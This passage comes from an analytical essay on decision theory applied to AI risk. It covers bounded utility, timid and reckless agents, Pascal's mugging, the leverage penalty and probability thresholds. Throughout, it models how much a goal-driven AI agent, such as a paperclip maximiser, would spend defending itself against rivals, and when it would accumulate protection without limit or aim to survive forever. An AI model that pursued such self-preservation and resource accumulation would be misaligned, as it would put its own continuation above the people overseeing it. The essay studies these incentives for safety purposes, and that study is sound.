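Human societies show a milder version of the same pattern. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) studies how growth should change when some technologies save lives and others threaten them. It finds that under standard preferences the value of life may rise faster than consumption, in which case a richer society puts safety ahead of further growth. Consistent with this, health spending has taken up a rising share of income in every OECD country with data, according to the economist Charles Jones's *Research Summary* in the NBER Reporter (2013), which describes his research with Robert Hall. Hall and Jones's explanation is that consumption within any period has strongly diminishing returns, while additional years of life don't.

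Jones (2023) applied this reasoning to the risk from AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. A year of life in the United States is currently worth about six times a year's consumption. Society should keep using the AI until that ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

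With logarithmic utility, the ratio is 6 plus the logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown, so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction. With CRRA utility and r = 2, the ratio is 7 times that factor, minus 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%. That takes four and a half years and involves a 4% risk. If the AI brought a 2% risk each year, the threshold would be 5 instead of 10, and society should not use the AI under either function because the ratio starts at 6.

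The ceiling's effect is clearer in a second model, where AI would bring infinite consumption at once but carry a one-time risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certainty is acceptable. The largest acceptable risk is 7.1% with r = 2 and 2.6% with r = 3, because even infinite consumption only raises utility to its ceiling.

If AI also lengthens lives by halving the death rate, the acceptable risk with r = 2 rises from 7.1% to about 30%. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so diminishing returns to consumption don't apply to them. If society discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% without longer lives but rises to 91% with them. Similarly, a ceiling on utility makes an agent with rivals unwilling to gamble its survival for wealth, but the agent may still accept a large risk now in return for a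 lower risk of destruction in every future year.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) then argued that the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests at least 0.01 for the first and 1% for the second. If an American life is worth $10 million, the third is about 180. With these values, safety spending should be 1.8% of consumption.

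The full model gives higher figures. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could in principle remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the average is above 8%, even though these figures exclude future generations. In some simulations it is best to spend nothing, mainly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

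The same formula gives the shares for the agents in the wealth example. Because a = 1, spending 1% more on protection reduces their residual risk by 1%. The linear agent's risk is 1 in 100, and its survival is worth exactly what it has left to use, so the product of risk and value is about 0.01. The CARA agent's risk is only 1 in 8,648, but its survival is worth about 55,300 times what it uses for its goal. The product is therefore 6.4, and the agent spends 86% of its wealth on protection. Compared with Jones's estimate for Americans, the CARA agent values its survival about 300 times as highly relative to its consumption, and its spending is 100 times as effective.

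### Timid and reckless agents

The CARA agent refuses to trade even a tiny part of its chance of survival for any amount of wealth. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the alternatives to this kind of caution are also hard to accept. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then one with a 99.8% chance of giving a hundred years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

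Anyone who judges such offers has three options, each with a name in the paper:

- Timidity means that for some payoff, a slight decrease in its probability outweighs any increase in its size, however strictly one defines "slight".
- Recklessness means that for any certain payoff, and any probability above zero, there is some larger payoff that is better to have with that probability.
- Non-transitivity means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

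Unless timidity is true, there is always a payoff large enough to make up for a slightly lower probability. Repeating this exchange can take us from a certain payoff to a larger one with any probability above zero, however small. If transitivity holds, the unlikely payoff at the end is better than the certain one at the start, which is recklessness.

An agent that maximises expected utility is timid exactly when its utility has a ceiling. Without a ceiling, for any certain payoff there is another with more than a trillion times its utility, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of the larger payoff is better. With a ceiling, some payoff comes so close to it that no larger payoff can make up for a small loss of probability. If the person in the story had CARA utility with r = 0.01 per year of life, they would accept three exchanges and refuse the fourth, which would replace a 99.7% chance of 1,000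 years (expected utility 0.9970) with a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years (expected utility 0.9960).

An agent that buys protection faces the devil's offers in reverse, giving up wealth for small gains in probability. The CARA agent prefers a 99.988% chance of using 1,352 units to a 99.98% chance of using any larger amount. But timidity doesn't determine how much protection an agent buys. The agent with utility y/(y + 100) is also timid, because its utility is also bounded, and it spends only 9% of its wealth on protection.

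Beckstead and Thomas also define negative versions for bad outcomes. A negatively reckless agent would rather accept a terrible loss for certain than run a tiny risk of a sufficiently larger one. Under expected utility theory, such an agent's utility has no lower bound. The agent that would give up any finite amount to be free of all rivals, because its expected loss is infinite, is negatively reckless. The CARA agent that spends 86% of its wealth on defence might also seem to have an insatiable demand for security, but it is timid, and there is a limit to what it would give up.

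### Objections to bounded utility

Timidity may seem harmless when the payoff is more years of one's own life. In *Summary*, a short account of Beckstead and Thomas's argument, Francis points out that timidity is much harder to accept when each exchange saves ten times as many other people. Each exchange then raises the expected number of lives saved almost tenfold.

Beckstead and Thomas strengthen this objection with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose the raffle is changed so that a winning ticket has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving only 999. That seems clearly better. The next change raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change looks like an improvement, so the last raffle should be better than the first,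 but a timid agent may have to deny this. An agent with CARA utility and r = 0.01 per life would accept the first change and refuse the second, because it values 100,000 lives hardly more than 10,000.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives an example with more ordinary stakes. An agent chooses between a coin toss that gives either many happy lives or one headache, and another that gives either vastly more happy lives or two headaches. If the utility of the smaller number of lives is already close to the ceiling, an agent with bounded utility may choose the first toss to avoid the possible extra headache. With r = 0.01 and 2,000 happy lives, any number of additional lives is worth less to the agent than avoiding a headache as bad as losing a millionth of a life.

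A floor on utility leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose a coin toss will bring either many unhappy lives or one lollipop, and the agent can change the outcomes to far more unhappy lives or two lollipops. If the original number of unhappy lives already puts utility close to the floor, the agent may make the change to get the extra lollipop. Beckstead and Thomas find floors especially implausible, because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. An AI with a floor would stop trying to prevent further harm once things were bad enough.

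Another objection is that a timid agent's choices depend on things it can't affect. Suppose that 3,000 happy lives may exist in a distant galaxy. The agent can create 3,000 trillion lives here if they do, or 3,000 lives here in some other situation that is a trillion times less likely. With r = 0.01 the agent chooses the second option. If the distant lives exist, it is already so close to its ceiling that nothing it does here matters much. It thus passes up a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. (CARA agents avoid the problem if the distant lives are certain to exist, or if their existence has nothing to do with the agent's own prospects. The distant lives then reduce the value of all its options by the same factor.)

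Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* ("fanaticism" is another name for recklessness), replies that the principle behind this objection, Separability, can't be right in general. Under Separability, if one option is better than another, it remains better when the same distant prospect is added to both. Russell considers a St. Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes, and two inferior lotteries with the same probabilities but with each prize one life smaller. By Separability, two copies of the St. Petersburg game, one here and one far away, are better than the two inferior lotteries.

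But one can link the lotteries with an extra coin. If it lands heads, the first inferior lottery gives 1 life and the second gives twice the better lottery's prize, minus 1. If it lands tails, they swap roles. Each lottery keeps its original probabilities, but together they always give as many lives as two copies of the better lottery, so they can't also be worse. Limiting separability to lotteries with finitely many prizes avoids this contradiction and still supports recklessness, but Russell doubts that anyone could justify the limited principle without also justifying the full one.

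An agent with bounded utility that acts on behalf of many people can also choose options that leave all of them worse off in expectation. The principle of Ex Ante Pareto holds that a choice that is better for some people and worse for nobody is better overall. Kosonen proves that an agent violates this principle if it ranks outcomes by the total well-being of everyone in them and then applies a bounded utility function to that total. Suppose an AI manages 10,000 units of wealth for 1,000 people, each of whom simply wants the highest expected share. If the AI spends 1% on protection, each person expects about 9.8 units. If it applies the CARA function with r = 0.01 to the total, it prefers to spend 86% on protection, and each person expects about 1.35 units.

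### The case for a bound

Bounded utility nevertheless has strong support in decision theory. Kosonen points out that the standard axioms behind expected utility theory require it. Under one of them, Continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is worse than B. Suppose utility has no ceiling and A is a St. Petersburg game that pays in units of utility. Its expected utility is infinite, and so is that of any gamble with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it. Every gamble between A and C is then better than B, which violates the axiom. By a similar argument with enormous losses, Continuity also requires a floor.

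An agent with unbounded utility can also end up paying needlessly. In one of Kosonen's examples, the agent owns a St. Petersburg game with a small bonus added to every prize. Once it learns its prize, it can pay $100 to exchange the prize for an ordinary St. Petersburg game. It will always do so, because any prize is finite and the expected utility of a new game is infinite. Before the game starts, it can foresee ending up with an ordinary game and $100 less. So it pays $50 to rule out the exchange, although it could have kept its original game for free by refusing to swap, whatever its prize.

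Beckstead and Thomas show that this kind of trouble doesn't depend on expected utility theory. Recklessness alone implies that some gamble is better than every one of its possible prizes, unless we deny that one option is at least as good as another when it turns out at least as well no matter what happens. The timid theories they examine avoid this problem.

Some of the objections to timidity also lose force if the ceiling is high enough. Refusing to trade a small risk for more than 1,000 happy lives seems callous, but this is less obvious if we replace 1,000 with 10^1,000. However, Kosonen notes that the bounds can't be too far apart if they are to prevent small chances of enormous payoffs from determining the agent's choices. So a ceiling high enough to avoid callous choices may be too high to keep the agent from gambling.

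Most of these objections are about what is really good, so they have less force as predictions about an AI or advice on how to build one. Russell distinguishes the view that value itself is bounded from the view that an agent should use a bounded utility function when it weighs risks, even if value is unbounded. An AI that cares about paperclips could have a bounded utility function whether or not either view is correct, and Forethought proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in this way. In practice, though, a utility ceiling low enough to make such an AI cautious may also leave it with little to do with its wealth except defend itself.

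## Can small probabilities be ignored or penalised?

An agent can also leave its utility function unbounded and change how much weight it gives to improbable dangers. It might assign a danger a lower probability the more is at stake, or ignore any danger whose probability is low enough. Philosophers have mostly discussed these ideas as responses to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a mugger makes a wildly improbable claim about enormous stakes.

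### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

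The stranger is almost certainly lying. One way to estimate the chance that he isn't is a standard formal version of Occam's razor, which halves the prior probability of a hypothesis for every bit in the shortest program that describes it. If his story takes 332 bits, its probability is about 1 in 10^100, which is low enough to dismiss a threat to a billion people but far too high to dismiss a threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The story can be this short because a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, a fact that De Blanc's theorem also relies on. So an agent that maximises expected utility and values every life equally should hand over the money.

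The stranger might also kill all those people because he was paid, but that chance is unlikely to exactly offset the chance that he will kill them if he isn't. Unless the two probabilities match to an absurd number of decimal places, the difference between them outweighs everything else the agent cares about. An agent known to pay will also attract more muggers. Similarly, rivals could bluff an agent into wasting its resources if it believed every claim about their strength. That is a good reason to ignore ordinary bluffs. But to an agent that takes 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at face value, losing everything it owns to liars matters less than the tiny chance that one of them is telling the truth.

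### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different answer. If one person's decision settles the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position. So before looking at any evidence, everyone should assign at most about a 1/N chance to being that person. A threat to N people then has an expected toll of about one life at most, however large N is, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Yudkowsky called this discount a leverage penalty.

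Yudkowsky also extended the argument to shared responsibility. At most ten people can determine an event through a chain of no more than ten people's decisions, and at most ten decisions of that importance can settle any one person's fate. The chance that a randomly chosen person has such influence over N others is then at most 100/N. He thought the same reasoning could apply to any point in a network of causes and effects, not only to people.

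The leverage penalty alone does not guarantee a finite expected toll. If there is a separate hypothesis for every N, each can add about one life, and the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, which makes the contributions shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.

### What the penalty does to the demand for protection

Suppose again that a rival of strength s causes a loss of L·s^b if it gets past the agent's defences, and that s has a power-law tail with exponent a. Without a penalty, demand for security has no limit once b exceeds a + 1.

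A rival of strength s puts s^b times as much at stake as the weakest possible rival, so the penalty divides its probability by s^b. The probability density falls from a·s^(−a−1) to a·s^(−a−b−1), and the agent moves the probability it has removed to the possibility that no rival ever appears. The marginal value of protection at x is then

L·x^b × a·x^(−a−b−1) = aL·x^(−a−1).

The growth in losses cancels out. What remains is the marginal value for an agent that can lose only L, so for every a and b the agent stops where that agent would:

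x* = (aL/c)^(1/(1+a)).

With the penalty, and with a = 1, L = 1,000,000 and c = 1, the agent buys 1,000 units of protection whether b is 0, 1 or 3. Without the penalty, it would buy 1,000 units if b is 0, 1 million if b is 1 and an unlimited amount if b is 3. With the penalty, its remaining expected loss is 1,000, and a treaty that made every rival 1% less likely would be worth 10 to it. Without the penalty, it would give up any finite amount for the treaty if b is 1 or more.

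Where the removed probability goes makes little difference. With a = 1 and b = 3, the agent buys 2,000 units instead of 1,000 if it divides that probability among the remaining rivals in proportion to their probabilities. A weaker penalty can also limit demand. Dividing the probability by s^d has the same effect on demand as reducing b by d. For the same a and b, dividing by s² reduces demand to 1 million units, but dividing by s leaves it unlimited.

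However, the penalty does not limit the demand for protection that requires no sacrifice, because even an agent that can lose only its planet takes all such protection available.

### Does a strong rival imply leverage?

The calculation assumes that more depends on the agent's choice when its rival is stronger. This is false for an agent that can lose only its planet (b = 0), so the penalty doesn't change its beliefs about rivals, however heavy their tail, and the agent buys as much protection as before.

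The agent also has no leverage over a rival that it could never stop. Suppose a = 0.5, b = 1, and the agent can buy at most a million units of protection. Without a penalty, a rival stronger than 1,000 has about a 3% chance of being stronger than a million. If the penalty applies only to rivals the agent could stop, that chance rises to 99%, so the agent would conclude that almost every strong rival is unbeatable. If it then grew rich enough to buy a billion units, it would have to sharply lower its probability of rivals between a million and a billion, though it had learned nothing new about them. A possible treaty would have a similar effect, because it would give the agent influence over rivals that it couldn't defeat.

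Hanson's argument also depends on what the agent values. The penalty applies when a rival threatens a million people because the agent could have found itself as one of them instead of as the one who decides. It could not have found itself as a paperclip, so when a million paperclips are threatened, it isn't surprising that the agent is the one deciding. An AI that wants paperclips would therefore have no reason to apply the penalty, however many were at stake. The penalty also wouldn't apply to a threat to make one person's pain a million times as intense, since this adds no more people.

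Yudkowsky's version covers paperclips if they count as points in the network of causes. But then the agent has to reason as if it had been drawn at random from a collection that includes paperclips, and any agent that can reason knows it isn't a paperclip. Whether this knowledge removes the penalty depends on which things belong in the collection, and philosophers disagree about that even when the collection contains only people. The penalty is therefore easier to justify for an AI that protects people or wants to prevent suffering than for the paperclip AIs that usually feature in arguments about endless accumulation.

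### Evidence the agent could never accept

Yudkowsky himself raised a serious objection to the leverage penalty. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky and reveals a control room with a button that would save 10^(10^100) people. The penalty makes the victim's prior so low that the victim would need more than 10^100 bits of evidence to believe the mugger. Human eyes take in only about a million bits a second, so no experience could change the victim's mind. A physicist would likewise have to reject a simple theory of dark energy that fits every observation if the theory implied that our descendants could use dark energy to create that many people.

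The stakes with rivals are probably much smaller. If physical limits cap strength at 10^30 and b is 1, the largest penalty is a factor of 10^30, which 100 bits of evidence would overcome. Yudkowsky made a similar estimate for humanity. If the hundred billion people who have lived so far determine whether there will be 10^80 centuries of life, their position has a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that, and he thought that looking around a room provides that much.

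But a stream of data isn't necessarily strong evidence. A weak rival might fake the signs of a strong one, or the agent's own sensors might fail. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the agent would see such signs without a strong rival, they can't favour the strong rival by more than a billion to one.

The agent can still respond to evidence that doesn't convince it. Take a = 1, b = 1, L = 1,000,000 and c = 1, and suppose it sees signs that are a billion times as likely if there is a rival stronger than a million than if there isn't. Its probability for such a rival rises from 1 in 2 trillion to 1 in 2,000. It still doubts that the rival exists, but it increases its protection from 1,000 units to 32 million because so much is at stake. Similarly, Yudkowsky's victim pays the five dollars after seeing the sky open, while still thinking the mugger is almost certainly lying.

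Yudkowsky was uneasy about this solution, and it gets odder as b grows. With b = 3, the agent still builds 32 million units, but against a rival it gives a 1 in 4 quadrillion chance. He preferred to say that if strong evidence appears for something that seemed almost impossible, the prior was probably wrong. A reasoner with limited computing power can't foresee everything its assumptions imply, so it should sometimes revise them. It should do this only when the evidence arrives, not because a mugger asks it to imagine the evidence. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't fully specified how an AI would do this.

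### An agent that really has leverage

Positions of great influence are rare, but someone has to occupy them. The first superintelligence might find that it has no equals and that billions of unclaimed galaxies are within its reach. Ordinary observation would then give it strong evidence that it was in such a position, and Yudkowsky thought people alive today have similar evidence about themselves.

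Evidence that the agent is early doesn't settle how much depends on its choices, because a small future and a vast one can look the same at the beginning. The penalty still favours the small one. Evidence about physics and the number of reachable galaxies would help more. The agent might also suspect that it is in one of many simulations of the early period, in which case it would have less influence over the real future than it appears to.

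If the agent's influence is real and it applies the penalty anyway, it will be too confident. With a = 1 and b = 1, it buys 1,000 units and puts the chance of a stronger rival at 1 in 2 million. If the original power law was correct, the chance is 1 in 1,000, and it should have bought a million units.

### Is the penalty dogmatic?

A more general objection is that beliefs should follow evidence, and that we shouldn't call something improbable just because its truth would be inconvenient. Kosonen makes this objection to people who avoid the paradoxes of the St. Petersburg game by giving it zero probability. An agent that pays needlessly because of such a game may have made a mistake, but it is hard to see why the mistake would be believing that the game is possible.

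A defender of dogmatism can reply that no prior comes from evidence. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 99 times expects heads again only because they started out thinking that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. If they had considered every sequence of a hundred tosses equally likely, they would have learned nothing about the next toss. We accept this preference for simplicity because we couldn't learn without it. Perhaps we can accept a prior against enormous stakes for a similar reason, that we couldn't make decisions otherwise.

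But many strange priors would also let us learn and decide. We could give simple hypotheses more weight in every case but one, or dismiss enormous losses but not enormous gains. We can't choose between these priors on usefulness alone. Experience doesn't settle the choice either, because having seen a few weak rivals doesn't rule out a heavy tail.

Hanson's argument is less open to this complaint because it gives a reason for the penalty other than avoiding unwelcome conclusions: there are too few influential positions for most people to hold one. But that reason applies only to agents that could have been one of the many affected. An AI that wants paperclips and adopts the same penalty to keep its expected losses finite would be dogmatic.

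### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A simpler rule is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this for the St. Petersburg game. Kosonen reports that, among recent philosophers, Nicholas Smith holds that a rational agent may ignore small enough probabilities, and Bradley Monton holds that it must ignore them.

The rule can't apply to every precaution that will probably turn out to be pointless. In an example from Russell, Kayla has a cough that is almost certainly caused by an allergy, but she misses her mother's birthday party because of the small chance of giving her grandfather Covid. Few people would call that irrational, so the threshold has to be low. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's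 chance of dying within a day. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks the threshold can reasonably vary from person to person.

Let t be the probability threshold. Under a power law, the chance of a rival stronger than x is x^(−a), which falls to t at x = t^(−1/a). If an agent ignores all rivals stronger than this, that value caps the protection it seeks. The table shows this cap for each threshold, using e^(−x) for the exponential tail.

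| Threshold | Exponential tail | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 9 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 12 | 380 | 145,000 | 21 billion |
| 1 in a million | 14 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 35 | 45 million | 2 quadrillion | 4 × 10^30 |

Under heavy tails, the cap on protection is often too high to matter. With a = 0.5 and a unit cost of 1, an agent that can lose only its planet, worth 1,000,000, buys 6,300 units of protection. A threshold of one in a million caps protection at a trillion units, which would affect this agent only if the unit cost fell below half a trillionth. Under the exponential tail, where demand is modest anyway, the cap from the same threshold takes effect once the unit cost falls below 1. With a = 0.5, Monton's threshold allows more protection than an agent could need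 if no rival can be stronger than 10^30.

If losses grow fast enough to make demand unlimited, the agent stops adding protection only when it reaches the cap set by the threshold. With a = 0.5, b = 3 and a threshold of one in a million, the agent would put everything it had into protection until it reached a trillion units. Kosonen points out that no threshold excludes exactly the choices that seem fanatical, because a probability just above the threshold can still justify any sacrifice if the stakes are high enough.

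The threshold also makes expected losses finite, but their size depends on where the threshold is set. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, an unprotected agent's expected loss is about L/t. If L is 1,000,000 and t is one in a million, that is a trillion. With Monton's threshold, it is two billion times as much. The amount the agent would give up for a treaty that prevented rivals from appearing depends just as strongly on the threshold, which Monton considers partly a matter of taste.

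### What counts as one small probability?

The cap in the table assumes that the agent adds up the chances of all rivals beyond a given strength. If it considers each exact strength separately, every probability is below the threshold and it buys nothing. If it divides strength into one-unit intervals, a threshold of one in a million and a tail exponent of 1 limit it to 1,000 units instead of a million. Kosonen calls this the individuation problem. One solution is to group outcomes that have the same utility.

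Grouping can have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose the agent can lose only its planet and treats defeat as a single outcome. With a = 2, L = 1,000,000 and c = 1, it would normally buy 126 units and run a risk of about 1 in 16,000. If it ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 30,000, buying another 47 units brings the risk of defeat below the threshold and removes the remaining expected loss of 63 from its calculation, so it buys 173 units instead of 126.

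Another solution, which Kosonen calls Tail Discounting, is to rank outcomes from best to worst and ignore a small share at each end. This avoids the problem of grouping, but like other versions of the rule, it can lead to inconsistent choices over time. Suppose a rival has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing and, if it appears, a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the planet. The combined risk is one in a million, so an agent with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would ignore it and sell a defence against it for a cent. If the rival then appeared, the agent would pay up to 1,000 to buy the defence back.

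Simple versions of the rule also imply that free protection beyond the cap is worth nothing, even though it can only help. Letting the ignored probabilities break ties between otherwise equally good options avoids this. But an agent that follows this version takes every free unit of protection, no matter how far beyond the cap, just as it would without a threshold.

### Ignored risks add up

Kosonen describes a case in which an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has only a tiny chance of success, and using it costs a little. If there are a million systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance, using them all gives a 63% chance of saving the Earth. But if every system's operator ignores probabilities that small, no operator will use their system.

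An agent can make the same mistake by itself. With a = 1, each unit of protection beyond the first thousand reduces its risk by less than one in a million, so it might reject each one as negligible. Yet a thousand more units would cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It could make a similar mistake if it had 10,000 potential rivals, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being strong enough to defeat it. The combined risk is about 1%, but an agent that considered its rivals separately would ignore every one.

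The natural reply is to apply the threshold to the whole plan, or to everyone's actions together. This works well enough for one agent buying units of protection. With separate agents, however, whether one should act then depends on how many others face a similar choice, even if they are far away and it can't influence them. The operator of an asteroid defence system could ignore the asteroid if there were only one such system, but would have to act if there were a million. Kosonen considers this a serious drawback, though Russell's argument about linked lotteries suggests that distant events must matter in some cases under most theories.

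### When other uncertainty outweighs a small risk

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) derives something like a threshold from a much less controversial principle. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Almost every decision theory forbids choosing a dominated option. Tarsney proposes that this is the only requirement, so an agent may choose any option that isn't dominated.

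That seems far too permissive. A gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or losing one doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain not to lose a life. But this can change if the agent cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure how much there is already. Counting each life as one unit, the gamble can raise the total to a given target if the existing value is up to two units short, and can drop it below the target if the existing value is less than one unit above. If the agent's uncertainty is spread widely enough, the two-unit range is nearly twice as likely as the one-unit range, whatever the target. The gamble then makes reaching every target more likely, so it dominates doing nothing.

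This requires background uncertainty with an exponential or heavier tail. Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about total value should have such uncertainty, if only because no one knows how large the universe is. One prior that cosmologists use for its volume has a power-law tail with an exponent of 2/3. As with beliefs about rivals, an agent's overall uncertainty can have a heavy tail even if the agent isn't confident in such a prior.

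When a gamble has a small probability of an enormous payoff, the chance of success it needs to dominate doing nothing can be much higher than the chance it needs for positive expected value. In one of Tarsney's examples, the agent is 95% sure that the background value is within 500 lives of its central estimate. A gamble has a 50% chance of losing one life and a chance p of saving two. Its expected value is positive when p is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing when p is above about 25.2%. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, those thresholds would be 0.025% and 0.3%, so the second would be twelve times the first. Against an option that saves one life for certain, an unlikely gamble can't dominate if its chance of success is much below one divided by the spread of the background uncertainty, no matter how many lives it might save. Tarsney thinks that spread is at least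 a billion lives for someone who cares about the whole universe, which gives a threshold of about one in a billion.

The same reasoning applies to buying protection. If the spread of the agent's background uncertainty is about a billion times the cost of one unit, the agent is required to buy another unit only if that unit reduces its risk by more than roughly one in a billion. However large the possible losses, it must then buy about 21 units under the exponential tail, 31,600 with a = 1 and 630,000 with a = 0.5. It would buy the same amounts if no rival could cause a loss of more than a billion times the cost of one unit.

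Unlike a fixed threshold, the one implied by stochastic dominance varies with what else is at stake and applies to groups of outcomes, so it doesn't depend on how the agent divides them up. Some people may find it too demanding, since it can require large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of success. Tarsney replies that the case for stochastic dominance is much stronger than our intuitions about such gambles.

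The result is hard to apply to some of the agents considered so far. An agent that cares only about its planet has no heavy-tailed uncertainty about value elsewhere, because nothing elsewhere matters to it. Tarsney's proof also requires the background to be independent of what the agent's rivals could take. This may not hold for an agent that wants as much of the universe as possible, because the possible worlds with the strongest rivals may also be the ones with the most resources in total.

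Even where the result applies, it shows only when the agent may stop buying protection. If losses grow so fast that every unit of protection is worth more than its cost, stopping never dominates buying more. By Tarsney's standard, such an agent could rationally stop at 31,600 units or keep accumulating protection forever.

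## What changes when new rivals keep arriving?

So far the agent has made a single choice, aimed at the strongest rival that will ever appear. If new rivals keep arriving forever and their strength has no upper limit, there is no strongest rival, so the agent needs a level of protection for each year. Let s now be the strength of one year's rival, and suppose it is drawn independently each year from the same power law with tail exponent a.

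### Surviving forever

With a fixed level of protection x, the agent runs a risk of x^(−a) every year. As *Survival Strategies* (2008) notes, anything that survives each year with the same probability below 1 has zero chance of surviving forever.

If protection changes from year to year, the chance of surviving every year is the product of all the yearly chances. When the yearly risks are small, this product is close to e^(−R), where R is their sum, so it is above zero only if R is finite. If protection in year t is t^k, the risk that year is t^(−ak), and R is finite only if ak is above 1. Protection must therefore grow faster than t^(1/a), which is the rate at which the strength of the strongest rival so far typically grows.

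The table shows the agent's chance of survival when a = 1.

| Protection in year t | 1,000 years | A million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 × √t | 94% | 14% | 0 |
| 1,000 × t | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 1,000 × t² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the third row, the yearly risks are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 3,000 and so on. Their sum grows by 0.07 percentage points each time the period doubles, so it has no limit, and the agent's chance of surviving forever is zero. But the sum grows so slowly that the agent still has an even chance of being alive after 10^300 years. The chance of surviving forever is therefore a poor guide to how safe an agent is over any period it might care about.

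A thin tail makes permanent survival much easier. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) considers an entity that keeps copies of itself in different places and replaces any it loses. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of destruction in a year, every extra copy divides the chance of losing them all by ten. For a chance of permanent survival, the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time. An entity that starts with one copy and adds two with every tenfold increase in its age has 13 copies after a million years and about an 84% chance of surviving forever.

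This works only if the copies' fates are independent. Sandberg and Armstrong expect "common-mode" risks, which affect all copies alike, to dominate in practice, and beyond some point further copies bring no advantage. A very strong rival is a risk of this kind, because if it can destroy one copy, it may well be able to destroy them all.

Sandberg and Armstrong also point out that the number of copies can grow at most with the cube of time, because nothing expands faster than light. If an agent's protection is proportional to the matter it has collected, the same limit applies, and the agent can survive forever only if a is above 1/3. For rivals that double in strength every year and keep growing for four years on average, a is 0.36, so protection has to grow slightly faster than t^2.8, which is just within the cubic limit. If rivals grow twice as fast, a falls to 0.18 and protection would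 have to grow faster than t^5.5, well beyond that limit. Even cubic growth must eventually end, because the accelerating expansion of the universe will put distant galaxies out of reach. After that, the agent can survive forever only if rivals face a limit too, or stop arriving.

An agent that wants to survive forever may still not buy protection forever. Suppose it values permanent survival at 1,000,000, places no value on anything less, and pays 1 for each unit of resources it uses for protection. Any chance of permanent survival requires unlimited units at an unlimited total cost, so the agent does better not to try. It would try only if resources became cheap enough for their total cost to stay finite, as they might with self-copying probes.

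### Why a discounting agent settles on a fixed level

Most agents would also value surviving for a limited time. Suppose the agent gets 10,000 units of utility from its planet in each year that it holds it, and counts benefits 1% less for every year of delay. Without rivals, its future would be worth 1,000,000. Each year it pays 1 for every unit of protection it maintains that year. If V is the value of its future under the best plan, then

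V = 10,000 − x + 0.99 × (1 − x^(−a)) × V.

If the agent survives the year, it faces the same choice again, with the same income, prices and beliefs about the next rival, so the best x is the same every year. The agent adds protection until the last unit saves only 1, which is the basic model's rule with 0.99V in place of L.

| Tail | Protection each year | Yearly risk | Value of the future | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
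|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 14 | 0.0001% | 998,500 | 99.9% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 125 | 0.006% | 981,000 | 94% |
| Power law, a = 1 | 900 | 0.11% | 820,000 | 33% |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 2,500 | 2% | 252,000 | about 1 in 600 million |

Under every tail, the agent is certain to lose its planet eventually, but it is still content with a fixed level of protection because the danger is spread over a future that it values less the further away it is.

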